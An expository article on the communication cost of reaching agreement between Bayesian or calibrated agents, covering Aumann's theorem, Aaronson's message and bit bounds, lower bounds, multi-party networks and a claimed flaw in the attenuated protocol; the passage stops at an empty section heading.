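# The cost of reaching agreement: communication complexity and tractable agreement protocols

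## The question and the concepts it needs

Two people who have seen different evidence usually arrive at different estimates of the same thing. If they are honest and would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, they can always agree by telling each other everything they have seen. Researchers who study agreement protocols, a subject between economics and theoretical computer science, try to find out how little the two can tell each other and still agree. A protocol here is a rule that fixes who sends what kind of message, and when.

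Exchanging all the evidence may take a prohibitive amount of communication, as Neyman (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, give the example of a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model's training data cover far more patients than the doctor will ever meet, while the doctor has felt how this patient reacts to touch, which is hard to encode as input to a model. The doctor and the model can't exchange all this evidence during a consultation, but they can exchange a few short messages, such as a probability and a revised probability.

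### What Aumann proved

The subject starts from a theorem in the game theorist Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). A person's prior is the set of probabilities they hold before seeing the evidence, and their posterior is the set they hold afterwards. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. For example, an event becomes common knowledge when it happens in front of both people and each sees the other there.

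Surprisingly, neither person has to learn what the other's evidence was. Aumann illustrated this with a coin about whose bias two people know nothing (their common prior is uniform over all possible biases). Each privately tosses it once; one gets heads, the other tails. Their posteriors for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3, and once they announce these numbers, each can work out the other's toss, so both move to 1/2. In a harder version, each person tosses several times without knowing how many tosses the other had. Three heads and a tail again give 2/3, and three tails and a head again give 1/3, but neither person can now infer the other's tosses from the announced posterior, and each may give more weight to their own. They may therefore still disagree after one exchange. If so, they announce their revised posteriors and revise again, and by Aumann's result this continues until the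 posteriors are equal, though he did not ask how long it would take.

To ask that, one needs the model in a form that allows counting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, uses a finite version. There is a finite set Ω of possible states of the world and a common prior D, which gives each state a probability. Each agent, Alice or Bob, has a partition of Ω, meaning a division of the states into non-overlapping cells. If the true state is ω, Alice learns which of her cells contains ω and nothing more; write that cell Ω_A(ω). The agents want to estimate a quantity f that takes a value between 0 and 1 in each state. Alice's expectation is the average of f over the states she still thinks possible, weighted by the prior:

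E_A(ω) = Σ D(ω′) f(ω′) / Σ D(ω′), with both sums over the states ω′ in Ω_A(ω).

Aumann's posteriors are the special case in which f is 1 where the event happens and 0 elsewhere.

*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson 2015), a talk for high-school students, gives an example with four states. A stranger is an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman, each with probability 1/4. Alice learns the stranger's sex and Bob learns the stranger's age, and f is 1 if the stranger is a woman and 0 if a man. If the stranger is an old woman, Alice's expectation of f is 1 and Bob's is 1/2. This difference is consistent with the theorem because Bob cannot tell whether Alice's expectation is 1 or 0.

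The proof builds a set S of states. It starts with the true state, adds every state that Alice thinks possible there, then every state that Bob would think possible in any of those, and keeps alternating between them until the set stops growing. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout S. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's expectation of f is p and Bob's is q. Alice's expectation is then p in each of her cells inside S, and those cells together make up S, so the average of f over S is p. The same argument with Bob's cells shows that this average is also q, so p = q.

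Aumann used a small example to show that two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. There are four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, and the event is that the state is a or d. Alice's cells are {a, b} and {c, d}, and Bob's are {a, b, c} and {d}. If the true state is a, Alice's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But Bob cannot rule out c, where Alice would be unsure whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1, so he does not know that she knows it.

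Alice and Bob can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities for the event. Alice first announces 1/2, which tells Bob nothing because she would announce 1/2 in any state. Bob announces 1/3. Alice already knew he would, but his announcement makes it public that the state is not d. Alice then announces 1/2 again. This time her announcement informs Bob, because in state c she would now be certain that the event had not happened and would announce 0. Bob therefore rules out c and moves to 1/2, so they agree.

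All of this assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's partitions, since otherwise they could not interpret each other's messages. Aumann argued that this assumption loses no generality, because a full description of a state already includes how each person gets information in it. Aaronson accepts this answer but admits that it leaves a puzzle, because a brain would seem to need more than n bits of storage to reason about all the possible states of brains that store n bits each.

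*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 1982) turned Aumann's remark about repeated announcements into a theorem. Suppose two agents have a common prior and finite partitions, and take turns announcing their current estimates, a procedure now known as the standard protocol. The theorem says that they reach the same estimate after finitely many steps. As long as their estimates differ, some announcement must split a cell in one agent's partition. Agents who forget nothing never rejoin the pieces, and a finite set allows only finitely many splits. This argument gives a nearly useless limit on the length of the conversation, because the number of states can double with each additional bit of evidence. The announcements may also give little warning that agreement is near. For any number k, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which both agents repeat the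 same conflicting estimates for k − 1 steps and agree at step k.

### Counting bits

Communication complexity, a field that Andrew Yao began in 1979, measures how many bits two parties must exchange to compute a function of their inputs. Alice holds one string of n bits and Bob holds another. They never need to exchange more than about n bits, since Alice can send Bob her whole string and he can compute the function himself. Some functions require far fewer bits, but most do not. Aaronson takes as his benchmark the fact that, for a random function, Alice and Bob must exchange on the order of n bits even to get within 1/10 of the right value with high probability.

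To see why, picture the function as a table with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, each entry drawn at random between 0 and 1. Both parties have a copy. Alice knows the row, Bob knows the column, and they want the entry where the two cross. Suppose n is 20, so the table has about a million rows, and Alice sends 15 bits about hers. That leaves 32 candidate rows, whose entries in Bob's column are unrelated numbers. His best guess is their average, which is near 1/2, and the true entry will be more than 1/10 away from 1/2 about four times in five. Letting Bob send bits too doesn't solve the problem. A conversation of c bits can divide the table into at most 2ᶜ blocks, each a set of rows crossed with a set of columns. Until c gets close to n, a typical block is still big enough to contain a representative sample of the values between 0 and 1.

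Now suppose the same two people need only agree, whether or not they find the right answer. Before either speaks, Alice averages the million entries in her row, Bob averages his column, and both get almost exactly 1/2. They agree without communicating, but their estimate is usually far from the right answer. Aaronson's analysis counts this as agreement because he asks only how long the agents take to agree, not whether they are right. Agreement with little communication is conceivable only because of that choice, which is also a reason to be careful about how much such agreement is worth.

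### Close enough, most of the time

Exact agreement is expensive: in the worst case it takes 2n bits, which is everything both parties have. Aaronson therefore works with a looser target. Alice and Bob (ε,δ)-agree if their expectations differ by more than ε with probability at most δ:

Pr[ |E_A(ω) − E_B(ω)| > ε ] ≤ δ, where ω comes from the common prior D.

If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for instance, the two estimates are within 0.1 of each other in all but 5 percent of cases.

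Aaronson considers approximate agreement more fundamental than exact agreement, rather than a technical convenience, because it captures what anyone would want from a theory of disagreement. His example is the probability that unchecked global warming raises sea levels by at least 30 centimetres by 2100. If any two people could talk for an hour and then have estimates within 1/4 of each other with probability at least 3/4, the world would look remarkably different. It would matter very little that their estimates still differed in the second decimal place.

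The probability δ comes from the agents' own prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the true state may be one that both agents thought extremely unlikely, and then the guarantee does not apply. A protocol with this property guarantees only that both agents enter the conversation expecting, with probability at least 1 − δ, to end up within ε of each other. Aaronson remarks that this is unlike real life, where opponents seldom enter an argument expecting to convince or to be convinced.

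### Calibration

It is a strong assumption that agents are Bayesian and share a common prior, and much of the later work replaces it with weaker conditions such as calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for each probability p she forecasts, the outcome averages p over the occasions when she forecasts it. Suppose she forecasts the chance of rain on each of 100 days. On 40 of them she says 70 percent, and it rains on 28; on the other 60 she says 20 percent, and it rains on 12. She is calibrated because 28 is 70 percent of 40 and 12 is 20 percent of 60. A colleague who says 40 percent every day is also calibrated, because it rained on 40 of the 100 days, but nobody could use his forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella.

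Calibration is attractive because it demands little of a forecaster. Anyone with a record of forecasts and outcomes can check it, without knowing what the forecaster believed beforehand or how she reasons. Collina and colleagues describe their calibration conditions as relaxations of Bayesian rationality, since a Bayesian who updates on a correct prior meets them, and much less sophisticated forecasters can too. But calibration is only meaningful over many days of forecasts, whereas Aumann's two people can settle a question that comes up once.

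### Three costs and a conjecture

"How expensive is agreement?" can mean three different things, and an answer to one may be no answer to the others.

The number of messages is the most obvious cost, and the economists' theorem leaves it open. Bits per message need a separate count because an expectation is a real number, which can encode any amount of information. In the random table above, Alice's average is almost 1/2, but its exact value differs from row to row. If she announced it to enough decimal places, Bob could look up which row she has and read off the true entry, so a single message would contain everything she knows.

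Communication complexity deliberately ignores computation and lets Alice and Bob think for as long as they like between messages. Real agents have limited time, so a conversation could take few messages and few bits and still require more computation than they can do. If a state of the world takes n bits to describe, a Bayesian needs a prior over 2ⁿ states and has to recompute averages over them after each announcement. Aaronson mentions n = 10,000, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ has more than three thousand digits.

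Aaronson observes that any two people will disagree on some topic, and that discussing it will probably harden their views, even if they respect each other's intelligence and honesty. Possible explanations include that people are biased, argue for sport, or read the same sentence differently, and he wanted to know which explanation was fundamental. In Aumann's setting, opinions become equal only at the end of a hypothetical conversation, and nobody had shown that the conversation would end within a lifetime. Aaronson initially conjectured that communication complexity might be a basic reason why even honest, rational people could agree to disagree. He considered computational complexity a second promising reason.

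Three positions have developed from that conjecture. The first is that the communication required is no great barrier for Bayesians. Aaronson reached this view, contrary to his expectation, after proving that on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough however much the two parties know. He then attributed lasting disagreement to a problem with the assumption of a common prior. The second, held by Collina and colleagues, is that the parties need not be Bayesian, because two parties who satisfy a form of calibration adapted to conversation agree within a similar number of rounds, and ordinary algorithms can satisfy it. The third is that some communication is unavoidable under any protocol. Aaronson's paper includes questions on which each party must send at least on the order of log(1/ε) bits, and Aumann's theorem does not guarantee agreement between people who start from different priors,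 however much they communicate.

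## Why a few messages are enough for two Bayesians

In *Disagreement is unpredictable* (2002), the economist Robin Hanson reviewed what economists had proved about repeated announcements. Some kinds of announcement settle a disagreement in one step but can require an enormous amount of information. Others take only a few bits each, but the parties may need an enormous number of them. Hanson knew of no bound on the total information exchanged.

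In his February 2004 talk *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, Aaronson traced his interest in the question to Hanson's home page. His proof that a few messages are enough starts from a fact in Hanson's paper.

### What reply Alice should expect

In a small example from Aaronson's paper, Alice holds a bit x and Bob holds a bit y. The bits are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Alice and Bob want to estimate f = (2x + y)/3. Alice doesn't know y, so she uses its average, 1/2, and estimates 1/6 if x is 0 and 5/6 if x is 1. When she announces her estimate, Bob can work out x and reply with the exact value of f.

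| x | y | Alice announces | Bob replies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 0 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | 1/6 |

If Alice says 1/6, Bob is equally likely to reply 0 or 1/3, which average 1/6. If she says 5/6, his possible replies are 2/3 and 1, which average 5/6. Either way, she knows that his reply will differ from her estimate by 1/6, but not in which direction.

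The same holds for any f and any common prior. When Alice announces a number p, Bob learns that the true state is in the group of states where she would announce p. The average of f over this group is p, because the group is made up of whole cells of hers and her average in each cell is p. Bob's own evidence can only divide the group into slices, and his new estimate in each slice is the average of f over that slice. Since the slices together make up the group, their averages, weighted by the probability of each slice, must average to p. This is Proposition 1 in Aaronson's paper, which he credits to Hanson.

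In Aaronson's example, Alice and Bob argue about whether anyone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050. Bob says the chance is 5 percent. Alice takes that into account and answers 90 percent. In an ordinary conversation, she might hope that Bob would move to 10 or 15 percent out of respect for her judgement. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90 percent on average, though it may be 85 or 95 depending on what else he knows. Ordinary arguments are far more predictable. In a 2015 talk, Aaronson described a friend who states a liberal opinion, hears a more conservative one and then revises their own. Everyone expects the revised opinion to be more liberal than the one the friend just heard, but nobody could predict that between Bayesians with a common prior.

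In the comments on the blog post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, a reader asked Aaronson whether two people could simply decide to talk in this way, for example about the chance of rain tomorrow. Aaronson answered that the theorem guarantees success if the two share a prior, are perfectly honest and rational, know all this about each other, know that they know it, and so on. He left the reader to judge how often that happens. Another reader, Olli Järviniemi, had written a two-player card game based on the theorem. A deck of 52 cards is one of the few settings where the players really have a common prior, and the game's website can compute how two ideal Bayesians would have played.

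Proposition 1 holds only if the average runs over every state in which Alice would have made the same announcement, including any that she can privately rule out. In Aumann's example with the states a, b, c and d, Alice opens with 1/2, which she would say in any state. If the true state is a, she already knows that Bob will reply 1/3. Somebody who had heard only her announcement would expect 1/3 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which average 1/2. Aaronson also states the proposition for Alice's private expectation, and Aumann's example contradicts that part. This error doesn't affect the rest of his argument, which needs only the version based on what Alice has announced.

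Hanson's own theorem, which is also about public statements, implies that Alice cannot truthfully tell Bob that his estimate will end up below hers. In Aumann's example, if she told him that she expected his estimate to be lower than her 1/2, he would infer that the state is a or b and move to 1/2 himself, which would make her prediction false. The theorem holds even if Bob receives new private evidence before he replies.

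### Mean squares

The next step turns this fact about averages into a measure of progress. Write a for the estimate that Alice announces and b for Bob's estimate once he has heard it. Both vary from state to state. Write avg[·] for the average over all states, weighted by the prior. Expanding the square of the gap between the two estimates gives

avg[(b − a)²] = avg[b²] − 2 avg[ab] + avg[a²].

The middle term simplifies. In the group of states where Alice announces p, a equals p throughout and b averages p, so the product ab averages p², which is also the value of a² there. Since this is true of every group, avg[ab] = avg[a²], and therefore

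avg[b²] − avg[a²] = avg[(b − a)²].

By Aaronson's Proposition 4, when Bob knows Alice's announced estimate, the mean square of his estimate exceeds the mean square of hers by exactly the mean squared gap between the two estimates. That gap is never negative, so Bob's mean square is at least as high as Alice's. The same reasoning applies to one person at two different times, so nobody's mean square falls as they learn more.

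In the example with two bits, Alice's mean square is the average of 1/36 and 25/36, which is 13/36. After Bob hears her, his mean square is the average of 0, 1/9, 4/9 and 1, which is 14/36. The gain is 1/36, and the gap is 1/6 in all four states, so the mean squared gap is also 1/36. If Bob spoke first, he would announce 1/3 or 2/3, with a mean square of 10/36, and Alice would reply with the exact value. The gain would then be 4/36, which is again the mean squared gap, because the gap would be 1/3 in every state.

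The mean square of an estimate measures progress because it increases as evidence spreads the estimates out around their mean. The plain average can't measure progress, because it always equals the prior mean of f, which is 1/2 here, whatever people learn. Somebody who knew neither bit would always estimate 1/2, so their mean square would be 9/36. Knowing y alone raises it to 10/36, knowing x alone to 13/36, and knowing both to 14/36.

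### The bound

Now let the conversation run. Call the announced estimates e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, with Alice announcing the odd-numbered ones and Bob the even-numbered ones. After message k, the speaker's estimate is still eₖ, since nobody learns anything from their own message. The listener has updated on it and now holds the estimate eₖ₊₁, which will be the next announcement. So the difference between eₖ₊₁ and eₖ is the disagreement that remains after message k, and Proposition 4 gives

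avg[eₖ₊₁²] − avg[eₖ²] = avg[(eₖ₊₁ − eₖ)²].

If the parties do not yet (ε,δ)-agree, the gap is larger than ε with probability greater than δ, so the right-hand side is larger than δε². Each message sent before agreement therefore raises the mean square by more than δε². The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their mean square can't exceed 1, and the parties must agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages, which is Theorem 5.

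With ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 1,000 messages. In Aaronson's example about sea levels, where two people end up within 1/4 of each other with probability at least 3/4, it is 64. Halving ε quadruples the bound, and halving δ doubles it. The bound depends only on ε and δ. If Alice and Bob each knew a million more facts, there would be far more possible states of the world, but the bound would stay the same because the mean square of a number between 0 and 1 still could not exceed 1.

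Replacing the cap of 1 with a tighter one makes the bound in the same proof four times smaller. If the prior mean of f is m, the mean square starts at m² or higher, because m² is its value for someone with no evidence. It can't rise above the average of f², which is at most m because f lies between 0 and 1. The total rise is therefore at most m − m², which is never more than 1/4. This reduces the 1,000 messages to 250 and the 64 to 16.

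Theorem 5 is consistent with the long, repetitive conversations that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed, but it implies that the parties thought such a conversation improbable beforehand. Suppose the gap stays above 0.1 for 10,000 messages in a set of states with prior probability q. Those states alone would raise the mean square by more than q × 10,000 × 0.01, or 100q. Since the total rise can't exceed 1, q is below 1 percent.

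Alice and Bob also need to know when to stop. Stopping as soon as one of them hears a number close to their own can fail, because if Alice says she is satisfied, that is evidence about what she knows, and Bob may no longer agree with her once he has taken it into account. In the paper Aaronson requires only that the parties (ε,δ)-agree at some step, which may depend on f and the prior. He doesn't fix the step in advance for all cases, because in some contrived cases the parties nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply at exactly that step. In the talk he gave a simpler rule. Before they start, Alice and Bob choose a stopping point at random from the first 1/(δε²) messages. The probability of a gap above ε, summed over those messages, is at most 1/ε², so at a randomly chosen message it is at most δ.

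### Disagreement as a random walk

Aaronson explains the intuition behind this short proof by imagining an eavesdropper, whom he calls Eve in the talk. She has the common prior and hears the messages, but has no other evidence. After each announcement, her estimate equals the number she has just heard. By Proposition 1, she can't predict whether the next number will be higher or lower, so her estimate follows an unbiased random walk. As long as Alice and Bob still have a high probability of disagreeing by more than ε, the steps are roughly ε or larger.

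The walk can't go on for long, because it takes place between 0 and 1. If Eve's estimate gets very close to 0, f must be close to 0 in nearly all the states the conversation has left open, and Alice and Bob probably both have estimates near 0. The same is true at the other end. Many steps of an unbiased walk cancel out, so after k steps of size ε it has typically moved about ε√k. It needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to get from the middle to one of the ends. With steps of exactly 0.1, a walk that starts at 1/2 takes 25 steps on average to reach 0 or 1, and with steps of 0.01 it takes 2,500.

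The steps in a real conversation between Bayesians would vary in size, and the conversation can end far from 0 and 1, as it does when both parties start and finish at 1/2. Still, the picture predicts that, to an observer, the opinions in a rational disagreement should wander unpredictably, with each party as likely to overshoot the other as to fall short, until the two meet. Aaronson remarked in 2015 that hardly any disagreement in history has looked like that.

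### Two bits at a time

Theorem 5 limits the number of messages but not their length, so it doesn't show that agreement takes little communication. Aaronson therefore gives a second protocol in which each message is one of three words.

The protocol uses another imaginary listener, Charlie, who, like Eve, has the common prior and hears every message but has no evidence of his own. Alice and Bob can each work out Charlie's estimate, because they know everything he knows. The proof does not account for how much computation this takes. When it is Alice's turn, she compares her estimate with Charlie's. She says "high" if hers is more than ε/4 above his, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. Bob does the same on his turns. Two bits are enough to encode the three words.

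A market with a public price works in a roughly similar way. A trader who thinks the price is too low buys, one who thinks it is too high sells, and everyone else revises their estimate of the asset's value. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) treats protocols of this general kind as models of financial markets, in which each trader reveals part of their information on their turn.

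This protocol also needs only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages (Theorem 6). The proof tracks the mean squares of Alice's, Bob's and Charlie's estimates, which can never fall or exceed 1. Suppose Alice and Bob don't yet agree and it is Alice's turn. When their estimates are more than ε apart, Charlie's must be more than ε/2 away from at least one of them. So either Alice's estimate is that far from Charlie's with probability at least δ/2, or Bob's is.

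If it is Alice's, she says "high" or "low" with at least that probability. When Charlie hears "high", he averages over states in which her estimate is more than ε/4 above his, so his estimate rises by more than ε/4. When he hears "low", it falls by more than ε/4. The mean square of his estimate therefore increases by more than (δ/2)(ε/4)² = δε²/32.

In the other case, Alice is speaking but Bob is far from Charlie. If Bob is still more than ε/4 from Charlie with probability at least δ/4 after her message, his reply moves Charlie in the same way, and Charlie's mean square increases by more than δε²/64. Otherwise, the distance between Bob and Charlie has shrunk by more than ε/4 with probability greater than δ/4, so at least one of them moved by more than ε/8 with probability greater than δ/8. By Proposition 4, such a movement increases that person's mean square by more than (δ/8)(ε/8)² = δε²/512.

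So each time Alice speaks before they agree, either her message or Bob's reply raises one of the three mean squares by at least δε²/512. Each mean square starts at 0 or above and can't exceed 1, so Alice can speak at most 3 × 512/(δε²) times before they agree. With Bob's replies, that makes at most 3072/(δε²) messages.

In his talk, Aaronson had sketched a single-bit version in which each party says only whether their estimate is below the observer's. Adding the word "medium" helps when a large gap is rare. Suppose that, as far as the observer, Charlie, knows, Alice's estimate is 0.2 above his with probability 10 percent, equal to his with probability 40 percent, and 0.04 below with probability 50 percent. If she can say only "below" or "not below", then "not below" covers the first two possibilities, and Charlie raises his estimate by 0.04. With three words and a threshold of 0.05, she says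 "high" only when her estimate is 0.2 above his, and he raises his by the full 0.2.

The constant matters in practice. With ε = δ = 0.1, the bound of 1,000 full-precision messages becomes a bound of about 3 million two-bit messages, or 6 million bits. At one message a second, the full-precision conversation would take at most 17 minutes, while the two-bit version could take up to five weeks. Alice and Bob could instead tell each other everything they know, which takes 2n bits if each has n bits of evidence. The guarantee therefore improves on a full exchange only if each has more than about 3 million bits, roughly the text of a short novel. For a doctor talking to a model trained on the records of many thousands of patients, the protocol would still be far shorter than a full exchange, but for two people comparing a few pages of evidence, the bound offers no improvement. Aaronson says that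 he did not try to optimise the constant, so the number of bits needed may be far lower.

Later papers state the result in different units. Collina and colleagues use messages, and *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* uses bits. Both are correct up to a constant because of the Charlie protocol.

### More than two parties

Most disagreements involve more than two people, many of whom never talk to each other directly. Parikh and Krasucki showed in 1990 that a network of Bayesians with a common prior will agree after finitely many messages, provided there is a route from each agent to every other and they keep using every link. Aaronson showed that in a network of N agents with diameter d (no agent is more than d links from any other), every pair (ε,δ)-agrees after on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages.

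His protocol picks one agent as the root and chooses two spanning trees, which are sets of links that connect everyone without forming loops. One leads from the root to all the other agents, and the other leads from them back to the root. The agents send their current estimates along the first tree, then along the second, and repeat. Each pass takes N − 1 messages, and after a few passes every agent's mean square is at least as high as the highest in the network beforehand. The factor d² comes from agents who are far apart. If two of them disagree, a path of at most 2d links joins them through the root, and the disagreement may be spread evenly along it. Some pair of neighbours on the path must differ by at least 1/(2d) of the gap between the two agents. Since progress depends on the square of the gap between neighbours, it can be smaller by a factor of about 4d².

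The shape of the network therefore matters more than its size. If one of 100 agents is at the centre and the others talk only to that agent, the diameter is 2 and Nd² is 400. If they stand in a line and talk only to their neighbours, the diameter is 99 and Nd² is about 980,000. These figures apply to each pair separately. To have all the pairs agree at once with probability 1 − δ, Aaronson replaces δ with δ/N², which multiplies the bound by 10,000 for 100 agents. He uses the trees for convenience and notes that sending messages in random order would also work. He also expects a better bound if many agents can talk at the same time.

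## How slow a conversation can be, and what no protocol avoids

Theorem 5 sets a maximum of 1/(δε²) messages, but leaves open whether any conversation between Bayesians takes that long. In his 2004 talk, Aaronson said that on the order of log(1/ε) steps are usually enough for ordinary functions, and that he had to design a bizarre one to get a slow conversation. He conjectured that for some functions every protocol needs about 1/ε² bits, and that the standard protocol is always the best one. He had proved neither conjecture by the time of the paper, in which he argues against the second.

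### The least that any protocol needs

Suppose Alice holds a whole number x between 1 and 2ⁿ, and Bob holds a whole number y in the same range. All pairs are equally likely, and the two want to estimate f = (x + y)/2ⁿ⁺¹. Write x̂ for Bob's best guess of x and ŷ for Alice's best guess of y. Alice's estimate is (x + ŷ)/2ⁿ⁺¹ and Bob's is (x̂ + y)/2ⁿ⁺¹, so they differ by

[(x − x̂) − (y − ŷ)]/2ⁿ⁺¹.

This gap is at most ε only if x falls in a window that covers a fraction 4ε of the numbers from 1 to 2ⁿ. The window's position depends on y and on what the two have told each other.

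If Alice has sent t bits, Bob has received one of at most 2ᵗ possible messages. Each message corresponds to one window, so together the windows cover at most a fraction 4ε × 2ᵗ of the possible values of x, and the probability of agreement can't be higher than that. For them to agree with probability 1 − δ, Alice must therefore send at least about log₂((1 − δ)/ε) − 2 bits, and by the same argument so must Bob. This bound, Proposition 3, applies to every possible protocol and is the best lower bound that Aaronson could prove.

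With ε = 0.001 and δ = 1/2, the minimum is only 7 bits from each party. Nine bits from each are enough to guarantee agreement for this f, because if both send the nine leading binary digits of their numbers, their estimates are always within 1/1024 of each other. Making ε a thousand times smaller adds about ten bits for each party.

The number of bits exchanged becomes large only when the parties want to agree almost exactly. If ε is 2⁻ⁿ and δ is 0, each must send nearly all of their n bits, so exact agreement can take close to the full 2n bits. That is about twice the communication needed for one party to compute f, because agreement requires both to have the same estimate. Even rough agreement can require both to speak, as in the earlier example with f = (2x + y)/3.

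### Each answer raises a new question

To show that the standard protocol can be slow, Aaronson constructs a case in which every announcement settles one disagreement and starts another. Alice holds n values x₁, …, xₙ and Bob holds y₁, …, yₙ. Each value is +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. They want to estimate

F = 1/2 + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + y₂x₃ + … + xₙyₙ).

To keep the quantity between 0 and 1, they estimate f rather than F, where f equals F if F is in that range, 0 if F is below it, and 1 if F is above it.

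At first Alice knows only the term x₁, because every other term contains one of Bob's values and averages to zero for her. Her estimate is 2ε above or below 1/2. Bob cannot predict any of the terms, so his estimate is 1/2. Once Alice announces her estimate, Bob knows x₁. That removes the original disagreement, but he can now also work out x₁y₁, which Alice can't. When he announces his new estimate, Alice learns y₁ and can work out y₁x₂, which Bob can't.

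Suppose ε is 0.001, x₁ is +1, and y₁, x₂ and y₂ are all −1. The conversation begins like this:

| Message | Speaker | Term the speaker has just worked out | Estimate announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | x₁ = +1 | 0.502 |
| 2 | Bob | x₁y₁ = −1 | 0.500 |
| 3 | Alice | y₁x₂ = +1 | 0.502 |
| 4 | Bob | x₂y₂ = +1 | 0.504 |

The parties stay 0.002 (2ε) apart until they run out of values. Their announcements follow the unbiased random walk that Aaronson used to explain Theorem 5.

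For the argument to work, the walk must rarely get near 0 or 1, where the cut-off would shrink the disagreement. Aaronson therefore sets

n = 1/(64ε² ln(6/((1 − δ)ε²))).

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 1/2, n is about 959, and the standard protocol takes about 1,900 messages. A walk of 1,900 steps, each of size 0.002, typically ends only about 0.09 from its start. This is the lower-bound half of Theorem 7: the number of messages is at least on the order of 1/ε² divided by a logarithm.

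Theorem 5 allows up to 2 million messages for the same ε and δ, about a thousand times as many as the conversation in Aaronson's example uses. But the number of messages in the example grows almost as fast as the upper bound, which is proportional to 1/ε². If ε becomes ten times smaller, the conversation becomes about 78 times longer, and the upper bound becomes 100 times larger.

The 1,900 messages also amount to a full exchange of evidence. Each party holds 959 bits, and each announcement reveals one of them. Alice and Bob could instead have sent everything they knew in two messages of 959 bits each. For this function, the standard protocol takes as much communication as telling each other everything.

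Theorem 7 requires a different function for each ε. In Theorem 8, Aaronson makes the terms shrink as the conversation goes on, so that one function gives slow conversations over a wide range of ε. For any small positive γ, he divides the terms containing xᵢ by i raised to the power 1/(2 − γ). The disagreement then drops below ε only after on the order of 1/ε²⁻ᵞ messages. He needs γ to be positive so that the squares of the steps have a finite sum. Otherwise a long enough walk would spread beyond the interval from 0 to 1.

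### Fading out instead of stopping

If Alice and Bob stop partway through the conversation in Theorem 7, the last message has always revealed a value that lets the listener work out a new term, and they are still 2ε apart. Aaronson proposes the attenuated protocol, in which they end the conversation gradually by making each successive bit less reliable.

Alice takes her first k values, where k = 8 ln(2/δ). With probability 1/k she replaces the first with a coin flip, with probability 2/k the second, and so on up to the last, which she always replaces. Bob does the same with his. Neither needs to see the other's bits before sending, so each can put all k bits into one message. With δ = 1/2, k is about 11 for any ε. By Aaronson's account, two messages of about 11 bits therefore replace 1,900 announcements.

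He reasons that the cost of a drop in reliability grows with the square of the drop. One drop from full reliability to none leaves a gap of 2ε. Eleven equal drops would leave eleven gaps of 2ε/11. Because their signs are random, these gaps would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be 2ε/√11, or about 0.6ε.

Aaronson's proof appears to contain a mistake. He calculates Bob's estimate as if Bob scaled down Alice's true value, but Bob has only the noisy copy to scale down. When the noise has reversed a value, Bob moves his estimate the wrong way, while Alice continues to use the true value. Repeating the calculation with the bits the parties actually receive gives a typical gap of about 5ε, larger than the 2ε they started with. Another version of Aaronson's paper contains the same proof.

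The slow half of Theorem 7 doesn't depend on this calculation, but the evidence that a much shorter protocol exists for the same function is now doubtful. The same doubt applies to Theorem 8, where Aaronson claims that the attenuated protocol needs two messages of on the order of 1/ε bits and omits the proof because it is almost identical to that of Theorem 7. Some other short protocol may still work. If none does, the function in Theorem 7 would be a candidate for the case Aaronson was unable to find, in which every protocol needs many bits.

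### Unlucky states and wrong priors

The upper bound applies to the average over the prior, so it allows very long conversations in particular states. Aaronson notes that one can easily construct cases in which the two-bit version of the standard protocol needs on the order of n bits in some state.

For example, we can change the function in Theorem 7 so that the sum stops permanently once the estimate reaches 0 or 1. The parties can then hold any number of bits, because in nearly every state the estimate reaches 0 or 1 long before the bits run out. But in one state the terms alternate between +1 and −1, so the estimate keeps moving between 0.502 and 0.500, and the parties stay about 0.002 apart until they have exchanged all their bits. If each holds a million bits, that takes 2 million messages. The prior probability of this state is 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so it has practically no effect on the average.

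Aaronson conjectures that for some functions and priors, any protocol that brings the parties within ε of each other in every state must use on the order of n bits.

Unlucky states matter more if the shared prior is wrong about the world. If the error is mild, with no state more than ten times as likely as the prior implies, the true probability of a gap above ε is at most 10δ. Alice and Bob can compensate by aiming for a δ ten times smaller, which multiplies the bound on messages by ten. If the error is severe, the world may usually be in a state like the one with alternating terms, and Aaronson thinks it is difficult to prove anything in that case. He leaves open whether Alice and Bob could still agree quickly when the true distribution differs from their prior.

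Reaching an agreement that will never break down can also take a very long time. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies parties who repeatedly tell each other which action they think best. An agreement is lasting if the chosen action would never change, however long the conversation continued. In some of the paper's cases, lasting agreement takes a number of steps proportional to n, the number of different observations each party might make. Either party could instead report its observation outright in log₂ n bits, which is 20 bits when n is a million.

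### The gap between the bounds

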